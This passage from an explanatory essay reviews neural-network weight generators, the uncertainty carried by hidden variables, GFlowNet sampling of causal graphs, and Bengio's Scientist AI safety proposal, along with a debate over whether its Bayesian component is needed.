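1. Draw random noise $w_0$, a saved network $w_1$ and a time $t$ between 0 and 1.
2. Mix the two: $w_t=(1-t)\,w_0+t\,w_1$.
3. Train the generator to predict the direction $w_1-w_0$ from $w_t$ and $t$.
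4. To make a new network, start from fresh noise and follow the predicted directions in small steps from $t=0$ to $t=1$.

For a single weight with noise −1, saved value 3 and $t=0.25$, the mixture is 0 and the direction is 4. Many pairs of noise and saved network produce the same mixture, so the generator learns the average of their directions. If it minimised its loss perfectly on a finite collection, it would return only the saved networks. Any new network it produces therefore depends on how it falls short of that minimum.

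Copying is also a problem in practice. Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested four generators in *Generative Modeling of Weights* and found that they mostly reproduced saved networks or blends of them. For three of the four, the table compares the average distance from a saved network to the nearest other saved network with the average distance from a generated network to the nearest saved one.

| Generator | Saved network to nearest other | Generated network to nearest saved |
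|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Representations | 50.0 | 8.11 |
| G.pt | 3.64 | 2.25 |
| HyperDiffusion | 109.5 | 7.03 |

Adding random noise to a saved network also produces a "new" one. This was generally as good as using these three generators to get networks that behaved differently and still worked well.

The fourth generator, a diffusion model called p-diff, did better than noise. It was trained on 300 sets of weights from consecutive steps of a single training run, which covered only a narrow region. Averaging 16 of those sets gave about the same accuracy and novelty as p-diff, and so did fitting a separate Gaussian to each weight and sampling from those. Zeng and colleagues also tried shorter training, other generator sizes and dropout, but none of these made the networks substantially more novel without making them worse.

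*Learning to Learn with Generative Models of Neural Network Checkpoints* (2022), which introduced G.pt, had reported a more favourable result. It tested whether generated networks were closer to the saved weights of a held-out training run than to anything in the training collection. This was true in every case for an image task and a balancing task, but not for handwritten digits, where the collection contained about a fifth as many runs. Zeng and colleagues tested only the digit version, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The earlier test may also have been lenient. G.pt takes starting weights as input, and if those came from the held-out run, a generated network could pass by staying near them.

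Interchangeable hidden units make the generator's task harder. When Zeng and colleagues reordered a network's hidden units and passed both versions through the Hyper-Representations autoencoder, the two reconstructions differed in accuracy by 6 percentage points on average. HyperDiffusion stopped producing meaningful shapes when the researchers added one reordered copy of each saved network to its training data.

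*DeepWeightFlow* (2026) uses unit matching to line up the saved networks before training the generator. In its diversity test, the generated networks differed from the saved ones but seemed to overlap with noisy copies of the saved ones, although the paper concludes that the generated networks are more than noisy copies. *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (Piven, Eitan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a generator that treats interchangeable units alike. Reordering the units of the noise reorders the units of the generated network in the same way, so the saved networks don't need to be matched. The generator was trained on up to 100,000 independently trained networks.

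The best evidence so far that generators can do more than copy comes from Piven and colleagues, who compared generated and saved networks on accuracy, on how much their errors overlapped with those of other networks, and on how similar their weights were after matching. A generator that copied would score too high on both kinds of similarity, and a broken one would score too low on accuracy. They report that their generator came much closer than earlier ones to the joint pattern of scores found in independently trained networks. However, the distributions of generated and trained networks could agree on these three measures and still differ in other ways.

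Piven and colleagues define their target as the distribution that training produces from random starts, so even a perfect generator of this type would not sample the posterior from Bayes' rule. Because Laurent and colleagues studied the same kind of distribution, the weights of interchangeable units again have identical marginals. The generator also adds a second network to interpret. The generators that Zeng and colleagues tested in their standard settings had between 223 million and 1.4 billion parameters, each with a single trained value.

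### Sampling hidden variables

A variational autoencoder generates an image by drawing a short list of hidden variables, $z$, from a standard Gaussian and passing them through a network called the decoder. A second network, the encoder, estimates which values of $z$ could have produced a given image. Training maximises the same kind of lower bound as variational inference over weights, with $z$ in place of $w$. The encoder outputs means and widths for the hidden variables behind each image, but every weight in both networks is a point estimate.

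Diffusion models start with pure noise and remove it in many steps, often adding a little fresh noise at each step. These random noise values are their hidden variables, and their weights also stay fixed.

If such a model draws a hundred different faces, the variety does not mean that it is uncertain about faces. Suppose a model generates adult heights, and two settings of its weights fit the data equally well. One produces heights of $170\pm10$ cm and the other $174\pm10$ cm. The total variance is

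$$\underbrace{10^2}_{\text{variation between people}}+\underbrace{2^2}_{\text{uncertainty about the model}}=104 .$$

An ensemble's predictions split into noise and disagreement in the same way. Someone who samples from only one setting can estimate the 100 but not the 4.

For diffusion models, *Uncertainty-Calibrated Diffusion for Reliable 3D Molecular Graph Generation* (2026) likewise attributes the variation from injected noise to irreducible randomness and treats epistemic uncertainty separately. It estimates epistemic uncertainty with dropout because training several large generators would take too much computation. HyperDiff instead uses a hypernetwork to generate several sets of weights for the diffusion model. *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* (2026) explains that HyperDiff measures epistemic uncertainty by the variation across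 sets of weights, and variation in the data by the differences within each set. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) puts an approximate posterior on the generator's parameters. Judging how far to trust a hidden-variable model therefore still requires several sets of weights or a substitute for them.

Hidden variables are sometimes readable. In a model of simple shapes, changing one number may enlarge the shape and leave everything else alone. But the data don't guarantee this. Suppose $z_1$ controls size and $z_2$ controls brightness, and define

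$$z_1'=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2'=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The new variables are also independent standard Gaussians. A decoder that first converts them back to $z_1$ and $z_2$ generates the same images with the same probabilities, yet each new variable now changes both size and brightness. No number of images can therefore distinguish this version from the readable one. The encoder's assumption of independent widths can favour some directions over others, but not necessarily the ones a person would choose. A typical diffusion model starts from noise that has at least one number for every value in the object it generates, and a single one of these numbers rarely means anything by itself.

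### Building graphs one arrow at a time

A causal graph is a set of arrows between named variables, such as "rain → soil moisture". A reader who knows what an arrow means can also understand a probability attached to it. Computing these probabilities is difficult because the number of possible graphs grows extremely fast with the number of variables. Five variables can form 29,281 different graphs without cycles.

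Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, sample these graphs with a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. This is a network trained to build an object in steps, so that it finishes each possible object with probability proportional to a reward. Suppose only three graphs have a non-zero reward:

- Graph 1 contains rain → moisture and has reward 6.
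- Graph 2 contains rain → moisture and moisture → crop yield, and has reward 3.
- Graph 3 contains only moisture → crop yield and has reward 1.

The rewards add up to 10, so the probabilities should be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Only graphs 1 and 2 contain the arrow from rain to moisture, so that arrow has probability 0.9. The arrow from moisture to yield has probability 0.4. If the arrows were independent, both would appear together with probability 0.36. They appear together only in graph 2, which has probability 0.3. Sampling whole graphs preserves this dependence.

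To produce these probabilities, imagine 10 units of water flowing out of the empty graph. Graph 2 can be reached by adding its two arrows in either order, so let half of its 3 units come through graph 1 and half through graph 3. Then 7.5 units must flow into graph 1 and 2.5 into graph 3, which gives the following rules:

1. From the empty graph, add rain → moisture with probability 0.75 and moisture → yield with probability 0.25.
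2. At graph 1, stop with probability $6/7.5=0.8$, and otherwise add the other arrow.
3. At graph 3, stop with probability $1/2.5=0.4$, and otherwise add the other arrow.
4. At graph 2, stop.

Graph 2 then comes out with probability $0.75\times0.2+0.25\times0.6=0.3$, as required. In a real problem nobody can list all the graphs, so a neural network has to learn the rules. One training condition, trajectory balance, requires for every route to a finished object $x$ that

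$$Z\times(\text{probability of the forward steps})=R(x)\times(\text{probability of the backward steps}),$$

where $R(x)$ is the reward and $Z$ the total reward. The backward steps say how $x$'s flow divides among the routes leading to it. For the route to graph 2 through graph 1, both sides equal 1.5: $10\times0.75\times0.2$ on the left and $3\times0.5$ on the right. Training reduces the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides.

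To get a posterior, Deleu and colleagues set the reward to the prior probability of a graph times the probability of the data under that graph, with the graph's parameters averaged out. They don't need to know $p(D)$, because rewards only have to be correct up to a constant factor. They use a related condition that compares neighbouring graphs, so each training step needs only the effect of adding one arrow.

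### How well the graph samplers work

Deleu and colleagues tested their method on graphs with five variables, which are small enough to calculate the exact posterior. Across 20 test problems with 100 observations each, the probabilities it estimated from samples for arrows and for longer causal paths correlated strongly with the exact ones. On simulated problems with 20 variables, the method was competitive with the alternatives.

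The results on real data were much weaker. Deleu and colleagues used 853 measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells and compared the sampled graphs with a reference graph of 17 arrows. The sampled graphs differed from it by an average of 22.9 changes, while a graph with no arrows would differ by only 17. All seven methods they tested had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55 for picking out the reference arrows, which is close to guessing, so the weak results may be due more to the data or the models' assumptions than to the sampler. Deleu and colleagues also warn that the reference graph may be incomplete.

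A larger dataset, which included experiments that disturbed particular proteins, is a better test of the sampler. On it, the exact posterior probabilities of the arrows had an AUROC of 0.816, while the GFlowNet reached 0.700 and a conventional random-walk sampler 0.665. So the GFlowNet's approximation lost a good deal of information even with only 11 variables.

Exact causal posteriors also have symmetries. Without interventions, "A → B" and "B → A" can fit the data equally well, and the posterior divides its probability between them no matter how many observations there are. This differs from swapping hidden units because the two graphs describe different causal relationships. Changing A and watching B can show which is right, so a scientist who sees the 50:50 split knows that the experiment is worth doing.

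Later methods also sample the mechanisms, the parameters that describe how each variable depends on its causes. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) proposes a joint posterior over graphs and mechanisms, and *Bayesian learning of Causal Structure and Mechanisms with GFlowNets and Variational Bayes* (2022) describes samplers that choose a graph first and then its parameters. If the mechanism is linear, a parameter of $2\pm0.1$ on "rain → moisture" has the same meaning as the weight in the one-weight model. The width is interpretable only for a given graph, because adding another cause of moisture could change both the parameter's value and its meaning.

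### Explanations that the sampler never finds

A GFlowNet's own weights are point estimates. The spread of its samples describes the posterior over graphs only if training has succeeded, and a reader cannot tell from the samples whether it has. In the rain example, a sampler that never discovered graph 3 would still produce clear graphs with plausible probabilities, but it would give rain → moisture a probability of 1 instead of 0.9, and moisture → yield a probability of 0.33 instead of 0.4.

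The main advantage of GFlowNets over random-walk samplers, as Bengio explains in *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference*, is that they build every sample from scratch, whereas a random walk can get stuck near one good explanation. But a GFlowNet has to explore during training to find the good explanations. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a simple chain of states whose far end has a high reward. If an untrained sampler stops at each state with probability one half, it completes a 20-step chain about once in a million attempts. Until it does, training has no information about the reward at the far end.

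*Mixture of GFlowNets* (Younis, Viviano and colleagues, 2026) states that a sampler's probabilities are guaranteed to be correct only at the global optimum, where the balance condition holds on every route. Training enforces the condition only on the routes it visits, so the loss can look converged while the sampler misses whole regions. The paper proposes training many samplers in parallel and using a classifier to assign each one a different share of the objects. On a plant-breeding problem with 1,024 best solutions, 64 samplers working this way found 39% of them, compared with 31% for 64 independent samplers and 20% for 64 copies of one shared sampler.

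By those numbers, deliberately dividing the work among samplers was better than simply repeating it, but even the best method missed about three-fifths of the solutions. On another test, with few, widely separated solutions, adding samplers did not help any method. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) reports that language models trained with GFlowNet objectives similarly collapse onto a narrow set of outputs, partly because the reward arrives only at the end of a text and partly because training keeps reusing a small set of earlier samples.

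### Bengio's case for sampling explanations

Yoshua Bengio, who helped to develop GFlowNets, wants to apply the same idea to general explanations of the world. *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment* (Bengio, 2023) describes a robot in front of two doors, with two theories that fit its past data equally well. Under one theory, the left door kills people and the right door leads to cake. Under the other, the left door leads to cake and the right door to nothing. If the robot adopts one theory at random, it will choose the left door half the time, and people will die in half of those cases, a risk of 25%. If it considers both theories, it can see that the right door is safe under either.

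Realistic problems have far too many theories to list, so Bengio proposes training a network to sample them in proportion to their posterior probability. A second network would learn to give answers averaged over the theories, and the system would reject any action whose probability of harm exceeded a threshold. He also wants the theories written in something close to natural language so that people can check them. In 2023 he described the existing work as fairly small-scale compared with building a full model of the world.

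Bengio acknowledges that the sampler could miss the correct theory and leave the system confidently wrong. His fallback is to make sure the sampler covers every theory humans have written down, so that no human would consider an approved action outrageously dangerous. Averaging creates another problem. If a theory with 1% probability predicts certain catastrophe and all the others predict no harm, the average risk is 1%, which might be low enough for the action to be approved. He suggests searching for plausible theories that predict disaster.

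*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) developed this into a proposal called Scientist AI, which favours theories that are simple and consistent with the data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent version. Its Predictor estimates the posterior probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. The training data separate facts, such as direct measurements and proven theorems, from records that someone made a claim. The Predictor must estimate separately whether each claim is true, which is meant to stop it from merely imitating what people say.

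For harder questions, an Explainer proposes relevant statements, and the Predictor assigns them probabilities. Suppose the question is whether a conjecture is true, and the Explainer proposes a lemma. If the lemma has probability 0.8, and the conjecture has probability 0.95 with the lemma and 0.3 without it, the answer is

$$0.8\times0.95+0.2\times0.3=0.82 .$$

A mathematician can read this explanation and dispute the 0.8. The statements also affect the answer directly, an advantage over an explanation written afterwards. Bengio and colleagues argue that a rationale that doesn't support its conclusion would violate the consistency required in training. They concede, however, that the network might contain beliefs that never appear as statements. When the Predictor answers without the Explainer, the reader gets only a number.

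The 2026 paper is a theoretical argument, and much of what it relies on does not exist yet. Bengio and colleagues specify requirements for labelling the data but no complete algorithm. Their accuracy results assume that training converges to the posterior and apply in the limit of enough data and computation. Under the safety theorem, the chance of training a dangerous Predictor is at most the share of dangerous Predictors among those with a similar loss, multiplied by how much training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities are small.

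### Whether the Bayesian part is needed

Online commenters disagree about how much of the value of Bengio's programme comes from Bayesian inference. One sceptic accepted that an ensemble of interpretable predictors as capable as the best existing models would be very useful, but argued that the whole difficulty is making them interpretable. Once someone has done that, the sceptic argued, training several of them should give most of the benefit without a posterior.

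A defender replied that an ensemble might need an impractically large number of members to approximate the posterior. The defender added that a Bayesian learner might be easier to prove theorems about, better at reasoning about very improbable events, and easier to control through a readable prior. The sceptic thought only the last of these mattered and saw no reason why it required Bayesian inference. The defender granted that a Bayesian learner with a prior over neural networks should, in the limit, behave much like a large ensemble, and that any practical advantage remains speculative until there is a concrete algorithm.

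The sceptic has the better argument on interpretability. Causal graphs are readable because their variables have names, and the Explainer's statements are readable because they are sentences. A single graph or statement would be just as readable. The posterior adds probabilities, such as the 0.9 for rain → moisture, which matter when several explanations fit, but other methods can estimate them too. In the protein study, Deleu and colleagues also tried repeatedly resampling the data and finding one good graph each time, which is close to training an ensemble. The resampling method had an AUROC of 0.548, against 0.541 for the GFlowNet, but both are so close to chance that the comparison is a weak test of either.
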